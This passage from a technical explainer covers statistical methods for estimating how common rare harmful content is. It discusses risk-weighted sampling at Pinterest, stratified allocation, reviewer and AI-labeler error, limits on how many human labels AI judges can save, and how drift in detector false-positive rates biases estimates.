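Pinterest has drawn daily samples with unequal probabilities for over a year. Its metric is a share of views, so an item with many views counts for more. Dobi and colleagues give item $j$, with $C_j$ views that day and risk score $s_j$, the weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + c).$$

The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant $c$ keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a score get the day's median. Pinterest uses $\nu = \gamma = 1$ in production. The probability $q_j$ that a given draw selects item $j$ is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With $Y_j$ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

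$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_jY_j/q_j}{\sum_j C_j/q_j},$$

where both sums run over the sampled items.

To draw the sample from tens of millions of items without holding them all in memory, the system gives each item a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes $-\ln(U_j)/w_j$, and keeps the items with the smallest results. It stores the views of each sampled item by country, content age and part of the app, so one sample provides separate estimates for each segment. A typical daily sample contains 10,000 to 100,000 items.

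In three policy areas, samples that used the risk score contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. More violations in the sample don't guarantee a more precise estimate, as the table above shows. The evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and 10,000 labels. The next table gives the simulation's interval widths relative to those from sampling by views alone.

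| Score exponent $\gamma$ | Interval width | Effective sample size | Violations in sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 1.00 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 43% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 8% | not reported |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1% | 20% |
| 1, moderate score drift | 0.69 | 43% | 1.2% |
| 1, severe score drift | 0.88 | 49% | 0.8% |

Using the score with an exponent of 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Views-only sampling would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match that. With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was wider than without the score, and the average estimate over 500 runs was off by 7.5%.

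The square-root rule explains why an exponent of about 2 did best. In this simulation, the odds of a violation rise with the 4.5th power of $s/(1-s)$, so for low-scoring items the ideal draw probability rises with roughly the 2.25th power of the score. If the scores were true probabilities of harm, the ideal exponent would be 0.5, and Pinterest's exponent of 1 would give no gain. Therefore, an exponent that works for one scoring model may fail for another.

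The effective sample size in the table is Kish's measure. With $a_j = C_j/q_j$ as the weight of a sampled item, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

Kish's effective sample size equals the number of labels if all weights are the same and falls toward 1 if a single weight dominates. But it ignores the labels themselves, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of finding more violations. With an effective sample size of 43% of the number of labels, the interval would be expected to be about 50% wider than with views alone, but it was 46% narrower. The measure can warn of extreme weights, but it shouldn't be used to predict precision.

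To test the effect of score drift, Dobi and colleagues made simulated scores worse at separating violations from other content and left the labels unchanged. The estimates stayed unbiased to within 0.3%, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate drift and 63% wider with severe drift. The effective sample size hardly changed, but the number of violations in the sample fell, so Pinterest's dashboards track both.

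For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend running exponents of 0 and 1 side by side for a few days, then choosing the smallest exponent that finds enough violations, as long as the effective sample size stays above a set minimum. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it runs the old and new versions together and checks that the estimates agree. It also resamples each day's labels to find days when a few heavily weighted positives dominate the result. Specialists review those positives before the team accepts a sudden rise as real.

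### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

Scores can also be used after labeling, as in PPI++. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each use helps. They took fully human-labeled datasets, revealed only the labels each method selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the average over all the labels. The data were three collections of human preferences between AI answers, plus judgments of whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems.

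Their reference method divides items into ten score strata, samples items from each stratum in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. When a quarter of the items had labels, dropping the strata raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62% on the preference data and almost tripled it for one question-answering system. Adding a score-based correction to the stratified method reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible linear coefficients, which a real team wouldn't know. Without score strata, similar corrections had reduced the error by up to 38% on the preference data, so stratifying and correcting evidently use much of the same information.

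Unequal allocation could change the error far more, for better or worse. Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to predict how much the human labels would vary in each stratum, and allocated the labels accordingly. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. In the worst case, the judge gave the answers in the top stratum a probability of nearly 100% of having support, while humans agreed for only 77% of them. The method cut that stratum's share from 25 labels to five, although the stratum still contributed a lot of the uncertainty. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations.

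Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten strata and proportional allocation. That's sensible for outcomes as common as theirs, because the standard deviation of a yes/no label stays between 0.3 and 0.5 when its rate is between 10% and 90%. In the running example, the two standard deviations differ by a factor of 27, so proportional allocation misses most of the possible reduction in labels.

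Strata can also help with estimation. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group items by a language-model judge's confidence and estimate the judge's false-positive rate and recall separately in each group. They restrict both rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels, which adds some bias but reduces noise. Their method's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. Without groups, it was up to 9% lower. The restriction probably wouldn't help with rare harm. If a judge flags none of 100 negatives in a group, the allowed range for the false-positive rate $f$ still extends to about 2%, which is twenty times the prevalence.

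### Pilot samples and minimum counts

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of each stratum, and a small pilot sample may estimate these too poorly for the allocation to beat an even split. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies experiments with a treatment and a control group, where the same formula decides how many people each group gets. It shows that with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the estimated allocation does worse than an even split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. The estimated allocation is less reliable when outcomes have heavy tails. A label that is positive once in 9,900 conversations is an extreme case, with a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of about 9,900, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

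If all outcomes in a pilot group are the same, its estimated standard deviation is zero and Neyman's formula assigns it no further labels. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) found that this made the average loss from a pilot of 30 infinite in six of nine simulated designs. For two groups, Yamin instead computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts the midpoints into the formula. This allocation stays close to an even split until the pilot provides enough evidence for an uneven one. Its average loss was at most 0.09 percentage points higher than that of an allocation that ignored the pilot.

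Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ observations for a total budget of $n$, which is about 660 for 16,800 labels. Half of them would be unflagged conversations, and the chance of finding even one missed case among those is about 3%.

Wei and colleagues avoid empty strata by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot sample. When harm is rare, the imaginary positive dominates the estimate. If reviewers find eight harmful conversations among 100 flagged ones and none among 100 unflagged ones, the method estimates the unflagged harm rate at 1 in 102, almost a hundred times too high. It would then assign 97% of the labels to unflagged conversations, and reaching a 10% relative standard error would take about 39,500 labels instead of 16,800. A pilot of 1,000 per stratum would usually reduce this to about 21,000. In Wei and colleagues' simulations, larger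 pilots also helped when toxic comments were rare, but with many strata the pilot used labels that the final allocation didn't need.

Another option is to label in several waves, updating the allocation after each one. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) developed this for medical records in which errors affect both the outcome and its suspected cause. It sets a minimum for every stratum, for example 10 records out of 400, because error rates can't be estimated in a stratum with no labels. The method is designed to estimate an odds ratio. With missed harm at one in 9,900, a minimum of ten labels would help little, because they would almost certainly include no missed harm.

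Strata with very few labels also produce unreliable intervals, because two labels are enough to calculate a variance but too few to estimate it well. In one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 strata with only two each, and halving the number of strata lowered the error.

Adaptive allocation adds bias if the team averages pilot and later labels. A stratum where the pilot finds no missed harm gets few further labels, so its estimate stays near zero, while a stratum where the pilot finds a case gets many more, which pull its estimate back down. For rare harm, low estimates therefore tend to persist while high ones get corrected. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 19 systems, 95% intervals that ignored this bias contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Averaging the pilot-based allocation with one based on the judge's scores gave a lower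 error than the score-based allocation alone for 17 of the systems, but the intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

For the running example, a rough guess at recall works better than a pilot of unflagged conversations. The team can estimate the harmful share of flagged conversations from about 100 labels, then use an assumed recall to estimate how much harm the detector misses. If the true recall is 90%, any guess between 80% and 95% gives a split that needs at most about 3% more labels than the best split. Because the team fixes the split before labeling any unflagged conversations, a wrong guess makes the estimate of missed harm somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it.

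## How accurate must the labels be, and can AI supply them?

All the designs so far treat the human labels as correct. But reviewers, like detectors, have a recall and a false-positive rate, and when harm is rare, reviewers' false alarms can distort the estimate as badly as the detector's.

### How reviewer error enters the estimate

Suppose a team measures the 1% detector's false-positive rate on human-labeled conversations, and the reviewers wrongly label 2% of its false alarms harmful. Those conversations no longer count as false alarms, so the measured rate is 0.98% instead of 1%. The corrected estimate is then (1.089% − 0.98%) / (90% − 0.98%) = 0.122%, which is 22% too high. Reviewing only flagged conversations also inflates the estimate by 22%. Of the 10,890 flags in a million conversations, reviewers would confirm the 900 harmful ones and 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

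Direct labeling is even more sensitive to labeling errors. If the true prevalence of harm is 0.1% and reviewers wrongly call 0.1% of harmless conversations harmful, a random sample appears to contain 0.2% harm, twice the true prevalence. With any of these designs, adding labels narrows the interval but leaves it centered on the wrong value.

Reviewers who miss harm cause the opposite error. If a share $c$ of the labeled negatives is really harmful, the detector flags those items at the rate $r$ instead of $f$, so the measured false-positive rate is $f + cJ$. Putting this into the correction gives

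$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta - c}{1 - c}.$$

One harmful conversation among 10,000 labeled negatives therefore lowers the estimate by 10% of the true prevalence. If the team used unlabeled traffic as its negatives, $c$ would equal $\theta$ and the estimate would be zero.

The next table gives the reviewer false-positive rate that would raise the estimate by a tenth.

| What reviewers read | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
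|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| A sample of unflagged conversations | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Flagged conversations | 0.9% | 9% |

The last row leaves less room for reviewer mistakes than it appears to, because the harmless conversations that a detector flags mostly resemble the harm, and reviewers misjudge them more often. A reviewer who misjudges one harmless conversation in 5,000 has an error rate of 0.02% on random traffic. If all those mistakes fall on the 1% of harmless conversations that the detector flags, the error rate there is 2%, which is enough to produce the 22% error above. A reviewer's accuracy on random conversations is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on flagged ones.

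### How often reviewers disagree

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) audited the default moderation of the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers read 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled, covering nine kinds of harm, and 1,000 random posts. They agreed on whether the post was safe in 91% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. A third researcher decided the 173 posts they disagreed on.

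The researchers judged 100% of the posts that Bluesky had labeled "porn" to be unsafe, along with 92% of those labeled "self-harm", 67% of those labeled "intolerant" and 51% of those labeled "rude". Bluesky's moderators apply the last two labels by hand, so much of the disagreement is between humans. An estimate of how common rude posts are would be about half as high if it used the researchers' judgments instead of the moderators'.

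Some of the gap comes from missing context. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, and the researchers saw them without the posts they were replying to. The researchers upheld 91% of labels on posts that started a thread, but only 72% on replies. Reviewers of AI conversations could have the same problem if they see only the flagged message.

Singh and colleagues also looked for harmful images that Bluesky's automatic system had missed, by picking unlabeled posts that closely resembled labeled ones. Two annotators judged 36 of 289 such posts unsafe, with a kappa of 0.63. If both called those 36 unsafe, that kappa implies that they disagreed on roughly 30 others, so these borderline posts included almost as many disputed cases as agreed unsafe ones.

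Errors like these also affect estimates of recall. In the random sample, the researchers judged 27 posts unsafe, and Bluesky had labeled six of them, a recall of 22%. If they had wrongly judged 1% of the harmless posts unsafe, about ten of the 27 would be mistakes and the recall would be 35%.

### What second opinions achieve

One remedy is to have several people read each conversation and take the majority verdict. If three reviewers each wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms, and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly confirms only 0.12%. This would reduce the 22% error in the running example to 1.3%. It needn't triple the number of readings, since a third reviewer has to read only the conversations on which the first two disagree. The Bluesky audit averaged 2.09 readings per post.

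Reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because some conversations mislead everyone. Dobi and colleagues compared labelers at Pinterest on test sets that policy experts had labeled. In two policy areas, a majority of three trained reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, and a recall 3.3 and 2.8 points higher. In the first area, a majority of three AI labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below the single reviewer's, so the single reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7% and the human majority's at least 0.8%. If the single reviewer's rate was 2.7% and errors were independent, the human majority's rate would have been about 0.2%, so the reviewers shared many of their mistakes unless chance explains the gap.

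Experts can help correct these shared mistakes without rereading everything. If reviewers check 1,110 flags from the 1% detector, catch all the harm, and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms, they would report about 92 real cases and 20 mistakes. An expert can remove the mistakes by rereading those 112 conversations, about a tenth of the flags. If reviewers instead labeled 100,000 random conversations directly, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the expert would have about 200 to reread.

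Rereading only the confirmed cases can't recover harm that the first reviewer missed. It also lowers the estimate if the expert wrongly rejects real cases, but only by the share rejected, so rejecting 5% of them makes the estimate 5% too low. For rare harm, that's a much smaller risk than leaving the false confirmations in.

### AI labelers at Pinterest

A team could also replace the human reviewers with a stronger AI model. Pinterest does this for its daily metric and reports a cost per label about 95% lower. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the AI's results with majority votes of three human reviewers and with expert labels, and launches it only if the differences are within limits set for each policy. After launch, human reviewers check a random subsample of the daily items, and Pinterest periodically retests the AI on new expert-labeled sets.

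The table shows how labelers differed from a single human reviewer on the expert-labeled sets, in percentage points.

| Labeler | Recall, area A | False-positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False-positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans, majority | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
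| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Three AI labels, majority | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The AI majority is about as good as one trained reviewer, and newer models may do better. But even the smallest difference in false-positive rate here, 0.6 points, is six times the prevalence in the running example. The differences would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline items than a typical test set.

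Dobi and colleagues also report that the AI labeler's F1 score was within about 0.5% of human performance. This is weak evidence when the harm is rare. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, a labeler with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 score of 0.942. Doubling the false-positive rate to 2% lowers the score only to 0.938, a drop of about 0.5%, but on traffic it would raise the raw flag rate by about one percentage point, which is ten times the prevalence. The random subsample is the better safeguard if it has as many labels as the earlier sections call for.

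### When a second model saves human labels

An AI labeler is another detector, so a team that uses one on random traffic still needs thousands of labeled negatives to measure the labeler's false-positive rate. It's more useful on conversations that the first detector has already flagged, because harm is no longer rare there and makes up 8.3% of the 1% detector's flags.

Let $g$ be the share of the first detector's false alarms that the second model wrongly confirms, and $r_2$ the share of flagged harm that it correctly confirms. The crossover between correction and direct labeling applies again, with the flagged conversations in place of all traffic. Measuring $g$ takes fewer human labels than reviewing flags directly if

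$$\frac{g(1-g)}{(r_2-g)^2} < \frac{v}{1-v}.$$

For the 1% detector, the right-hand side is 0.09, so a second model with $r_2$ = 95% saves labels if $g$ is below about 7%. The limit for random traffic is much stricter, at 0.081%.

The next table assumes that $g$ is 2%, that the first detector's recall is known, and that the target is again a relative standard error of 10%.

| Use of the second model | Human labels |
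|---|---|
| None: reviewers read a random sample of flags | 1,110 |
| It labels all flags, and reviewers label false alarms to measure $g$ | 280 |
| It sorts the flags, and reviewers sample confirmed and rejected ones separately | 140 |

The third option also has the advantage of not relying on an estimate of $g$ or $r_2$ from other data. But 140 labels is too few in practice. About 88 of them would go to items that the first model flagged and the second rejected, and two times out of three, none of those items would be harmful. The estimate would then be about 5% too low, and its standard error would be too small. A few hundred labels would be safer.

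If the team also has to measure the first detector's recall by reading unflagged conversations, the second model helps much less. The total falls from 16,800 labels to about 12,100, of which 11,000 are for the unflagged conversations.

The team must measure $g$ on the first detector's false alarms, because two language models may wrongly flag the same conversations. Suppose the second model has a false-positive rate of 0.1% on random traffic. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, $g$ is also 0.1%. If all of its errors fall among the first detector's flags, $g$ is 10%, and using its labels without correction would roughly double the prevalence estimate.

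### Does the factor-of-two limit apply to rare harm?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels an AI judge can save. In their setting, a model answers questions, humans score a random sample of the answers as good or bad, and a judge scores all of them. They showed that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of

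$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. They then showed that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human scores no more often than the model gives good answers. In that case, even unlimited AI labels are worth no more than doubling the human ones.

In experiments with models from 2024, the savings were often well below a factor of two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

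For a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, the model gives "good answers" 99.9% of the time. A judge avoids the limit only if it is more than 99.9% accurate, so its missed cases and false alarms together must be rarer than the harm. This is equivalent to $v$ > 50%, meaning that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct.

| | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations judged correctly | 98.99% | 99.89% | 99.98% |
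| Limit on the saving | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Actual saving | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

The limit of 10 comes from an extension of the theorem to better judges. A judge that makes a fifth as many errors as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 10.

So the factor-of-two limit also applies to rare harm, unless the judge is extremely accurate. A judge that is stronger than the model it assesses can still be subject to the limit. A judge that is right 90% of the time can save more than half of the labels if the model fails 30% of its tasks, but one that is right 99% of the time saves only 7% if the model causes harm in one conversation in 1,000.

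Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a planning formula. If a study would need $n^*$ human ratings without AI, adding AI ratings can reduce that number to $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ at best. For example, with $n^*$ = 200 and $\rho^2$ = 0.7, the minimum is 60 human ratings, and adding 2,000 AI ratings reduces the number needed to 65. Using the formula requires an estimate of $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, which may contain no positives if the harm is rare.

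The limit also assumes that humans label a simple random sample. Dorner and colleagues note that other sampling designs may do better, and they do when harm is rare. Stratifying by the 1% detector's flags reduces the labels needed from 100,000 to 16,800, a factor of six, while the theorem limits the same detector to a factor of two under random sampling. Among flagged conversations, the second model from the previous example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.75, so it can cut the labels needed there by a factor of four.

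### Testing or bounding a rate with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a team only needs to show that a harm is rarer than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this. If the prevalence were exactly at the limit $\theta_{\max}$, the judge's flag rate would be $p^* = f + J\theta_{\max}$. The test estimates $p^*$ from human labels and declares the harm rarer than the limit if the observed flag rate is low enough:

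$$\hat p < \hat p^* - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p^*(1-\hat p^*)}{n} + \theta_{\max}^2\,\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{m_1} + (1-\theta_{\max})^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m_0}}.$$

The margin accounts for sampling error in the flag rate, recall and false-positive rate, and limits the chance of passing an unsafe model to about 5%. The test assumes $f$ and $r$ are the same in the labeled data and the data under test. It also uses a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

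They also derived the condition under which the judge gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone. If the test is meant to show that a harm's prevalence is below 0.2%, and the true prevalence is 0.1%, a judge with 90% recall meets this condition only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.045%. Neither detector in the running example meets it.

A test with too few labeled negatives rarely passes a safe model. Suppose there is no harm, and a team uses the 0.1% detector with 1,000 labeled negatives to show that the prevalence is below 0.1%. The test succeeds only about 8% of the time, when the detector happens to flag three or more of the negatives instead of the expected one, making the estimate of $f$ at least three times its true value.

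Shen and colleagues' constrained likelihood method limits each of the judge's error rates to a 75% interval from the human labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, with 10 false positives among 1,000 negatives, the interval for the false-positive rate $f$ is still eight times as wide as the prevalence. Constraining $f$ more tightly is risky, because a wrong value causes a bias that more data can't remove. By their formula, an error in the assumed $f$ causes 999 times as much bias at this prevalence as an equal error in the assumed recall.

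Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what a team can conclude if it knows only that the recall is at least $r_{\min}$ and the false-positive rate at most $f_{\max}$. The prevalence must then satisfy

$$\frac{p-f_{\max}}{1-f_{\max}} \le \theta \le \frac{p}{r_{\min}}.$$

The lower bound corresponds to perfect recall and the upper bound to no false alarms. For the 1% detector, guarantees of $f$ ≤ 1.05% and $r$ ≥ 85% leave a range from 0.04% to 1.28%, which is too wide to be useful. The range is much narrower for the two-model system described above. Its combined false-positive rate is 0.02% and its recall is 85.5%, and guarantees of $f$ ≤ 0.03% and $r$ ≥ 80% give a range from 0.076% to 0.132%. Establishing the guarantee on $f$ would take roughly 500 human-labeled false alarms.

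Agreement among several AI models cannot replace human labels on its own. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that the models' votes are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100% unless there is outside information about the models' accuracy. If three models flag the same 1% of conversations, they may all be right or may all have learned the same mistake. Some methods assume that the models' errors are independent to avoid this problem. However, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of public data that found strong dependence between judges, including two built on the same underlying model.

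Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits instead. Humans label items chosen with known probabilities, and the AI judge's labels only reduce the noise, as in prediction-powered inference. In a simulated comparison of four AI agents, applying one pair of judge error rates to every agent produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, while random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with biased judges, highly correlated judges, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of items. The method's intervals remained valid in each test because they depend on the random choice of items for human review, so a poor judge only increases the number of human labels needed.

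Both methods also let a team check the results as labels arrive and stop at any time. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't reliable when used this way. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed them after every item in 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 items, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Their own intervals contained it at every check in 99.5% of the audits, but were wider.

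Measuring rare harm still takes many human labels, even with random audits of this kind. In another of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, with human labels for 12% of the items, the average error was about two percentage points, which is twenty times the prevalence in the running example. The audits also can't correct for the reviewers' mistakes.

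## How long can a measured false-positive rate be reused?

As long as the detector's false-positive rate stays the same, a team can reuse one set of labeled negatives to correct the flag rate every time it measures prevalence. For the 1% detector, a relative standard error of 10% requires 1.25 million labeled negatives, about as many labels as 12 or 13 rounds of direct labeling. A team that measures monthly would have used fewer labels than direct labeling would take after about a year. With the 0.1% detector, it would have used fewer by the second measurement.

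Reuse looks much less worthwhile compared with designs that concentrate labeling on flagged conversations. The table shows how many measurements are needed before reusing a set of negatives takes fewer labels in total than labeling afresh each time.

| What reviewers would otherwise read each time | Labels, $f$ = 1% | Break-even | Labels, $f$ = 0.1% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 100,000 | 12.5 rounds | 100,000 | 1.2 rounds |
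| Flagged and unflagged conversations | 16,800 | 74 rounds | 12,000 | 10 rounds |
| Flagged conversations only, recall known | 1,110 | 1,130 rounds | 111 | 1,120 rounds |

At one measurement a week, 1,130 rounds would take almost 22 years. But the team can also measure $f$ from flagged conversations. About 1,250 reviewed flags from 12.5 million conversations are as informative as the 1.25 million negatives, and with them reuse lowers the total number of labels from the second measurement on. Each reuse saves about 1,110 labels, or about 400,000 a year if the team measures daily, and more if it wants separate figures for each country. The main obstacle to reuse is therefore that $f$ may change, rather than the number of labels needed to measure it.

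### Averages and trends

If $\hat f$ is too low, every monthly prevalence estimate that uses it is too high by the same amount. With 1,000 labeled negatives and one million conversations a month, each monthly estimate for the 1% detector has a standard error of 0.353 points, and so does the average of twelve. With a separate validation set of the same size each month, the average would have a standard error of 0.10 points.

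The shared error does cancel when the team subtracts one month from another:

$$\hat\theta_2 - \hat\theta_1 = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat f}{\hat J} - \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat f}{\hat J} = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\hat J}.$$

Fiedler derives this for comparisons between two AI models, along with its variance. For two separate traffic samples of $n$ conversations each, the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n} + (\theta_2-\theta_1)^2\left(\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right)\right].$$

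In the variance of a single estimate, the false-positive term is multiplied by $(1-\theta)^2$, which is nearly 1. In the variance of the estimated change, it is multiplied by $(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2$, which is one millionth if the harm rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. With 1,000 negatives, 100 positives and one million conversations in each period, the standard error of that rise is 0.017 percentage points. The team could report an increase of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.13, even though it could barely estimate how common the harm was in either period.

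It couldn't show that the harm had doubled, though, because calculating a percentage increase requires dividing by the starting level, which reintroduces the error in $\hat f$.

D'Agostini and Esposito (2020), in *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests*, found the same cancellation in a simulated COVID-19 survey. They simulated testing 10,000 people in each of two populations, using a test whose false-positive rate was 11.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The estimated prevalences were 9.7% and 12.0%, with standard errors of 2.3 and 2.2 points. The difference of 2.3 points had a standard error of only 0.7 points because the shared error cancelled, compared with about 3.2 points if the errors had been independent.

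They suggest a practical use for this. A country could test most of its regions with a cheap kit and use an accurate one in only one or two regions, which would then calibrate the rest. A team measuring harm could likewise measure one period carefully and track later ones by the flag rate:

$$\hat\theta_2 = \hat\theta_1 + \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\hat J}.$$

If $\hat\theta_1$ comes from 16,800 labels split between flagged and unflagged conversations, and each period has 25 million conversations, later estimates have a relative standard error of about 10.5%, close to what 1.25 million negatives would give. But the detector must perform equally well in every period, a condition D'Agostini and Esposito stress for a test used in different populations.

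### What a change in the false-positive rate does

Suppose the false-positive rate changes by $\Delta f$ and recall by $\Delta r$ after validation. A team that keeps using the old values gets an estimate that is off by

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,\Delta f + \theta\,\Delta r}{J},$$

where $\theta$ is the current prevalence and $J$ is the old value. Fiedler gives an equivalent formula for two models. If a shift in harmless traffic moves $f$ from 1.00% to 1.05%, the estimate rises by 0.056 points, or 56% of the true prevalence. Recall would have to change by 50 percentage points to cause an error as large.

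The formula doesn't include the sample sizes, so no validation set is large enough to prevent this error. A large one makes the result more misleading. With 1.25 million negatives and 25 million conversations, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.14% to 0.18%, which excludes the true value of 0.1%.

A change in $f$ distorts trends just as much, because it doesn't cancel out between periods. For measuring a trend, it is therefore more important that $f$ is stable than that it is known precisely.

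The lower a detector's false-positive rate $f$, the larger the relative change in $f$ it can tolerate. The tolerance worked out at the start, about 0.009 percentage points, is less than 1% of $f$ for a detector with $f$ = 1%, but a detector with $f$ = 0.01% could almost double its false-positive rate and stay within it. This is probably a stronger reason to improve the detector than needing fewer labels for the first validation.

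Reuse is also safer when the harm is common. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) calibrated Jigsaw's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, on human labels for comments from August 2021. They then used that calibration to estimate the share of comments about the news that were toxic in each week of 2022. Their estimates were about 7.8% for Reddit, 9.4% for Twitter and 12.9% for YouTube. At a prevalence of 10%, the same rise in $f$ from 1.00% to 1.05% would change the estimate by only half a percent of its value.

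Even for common outcomes, a wrong assumption about what stays the same can make a prevalence estimate badly wrong if the classifier is weak. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the probability that an item with a given score was positive stayed fixed while the mix of scores changed, which also changed the error rates. With a weak classifier, a method that assumed stable score distributions within each class, much as the confusion-matrix correction does, estimated a prevalence of 98% when the true value was 33%. With a strong classifier, it estimated 63% when the true value was 60%. None of the simulated prevalences was below 20%, so the simulations don't show how strong a classifier has to be for rare harm.

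### How much the rate varies in practice

The overall $f$ averages over many kinds of harmless item, so it changes when their shares change. The remote-work study *Who Is the Regression About?* sorted 35,618 job postings into ten groups by how likely the language model was to label them remote, given the industry, level and type of job. The model wrongly flagged 0.3% of postings in the lowest group (10 of 3,502) and 2.3% in the highest (50 of 2,159).

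If 65% of harmless traffic had the first rate and 35% had the second, the overall rate would be 1.00%. If the second group's share grew to 37.5%, the overall rate would rise to 1.05% and the estimated prevalence of a rare harm would rise by 56%, even though the detector behaved exactly as before in both groups.

Those two rates come from comparing the model's labels with a field that employers filled in, often incorrectly. The study's audit found that 86% of the apparent false positives really were remote jobs, and that the true false-positive rate was below 1% in every group. If that 86% applied equally to both groups, the rates would be roughly 0.04% and 0.3%, still an eightfold difference.

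Differences between languages are harder to establish. The commercial service that Tuzhykov tested flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages and 4.3% of those originally written in Ukrainian, but the confidence intervals overlap. All seven false positives in original Ukrainian were harmful messages with the harmful part edited out. The service flagged only 0.8% of harmless messages translated from English into Ukrainian, so Tuzhykov thinks the edited messages are a more likely cause than the language.

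The false-positive rate varied with the type of harmless text. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the edited messages, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of a combined 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. A detector's $f$ can therefore rise when more of the harmless traffic resembles the harm.

The detector can change as well. Tuzhykov sent the same messages to the service's next release a day later, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. Thirteen harmless messages gained a flag and three lost one. The vendor had changed only the software that passes requests to the model. The second run also gave the service the location of most of the conversations, but detections rose even for messages without this information. If the 1% detector's $f$ rose by 0.8 points on real traffic, the prevalence estimate would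 rise by nine times the true prevalence.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest report that in many policy areas, labeling quality and shifts in the mix of topics cause more of the day-to-day movement than sampling error does. Pinterest compares seven-day averages, and by its formula a daily interval of ±8% of the prevalence is narrow enough to detect a weekly change of about 6%. If the measured rate were 0.1%, one extra false alarm per 17,000 harmless items would produce such a change. More daily labels would also make this false trend easier to detect.

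### Fiedler's comparison of two models

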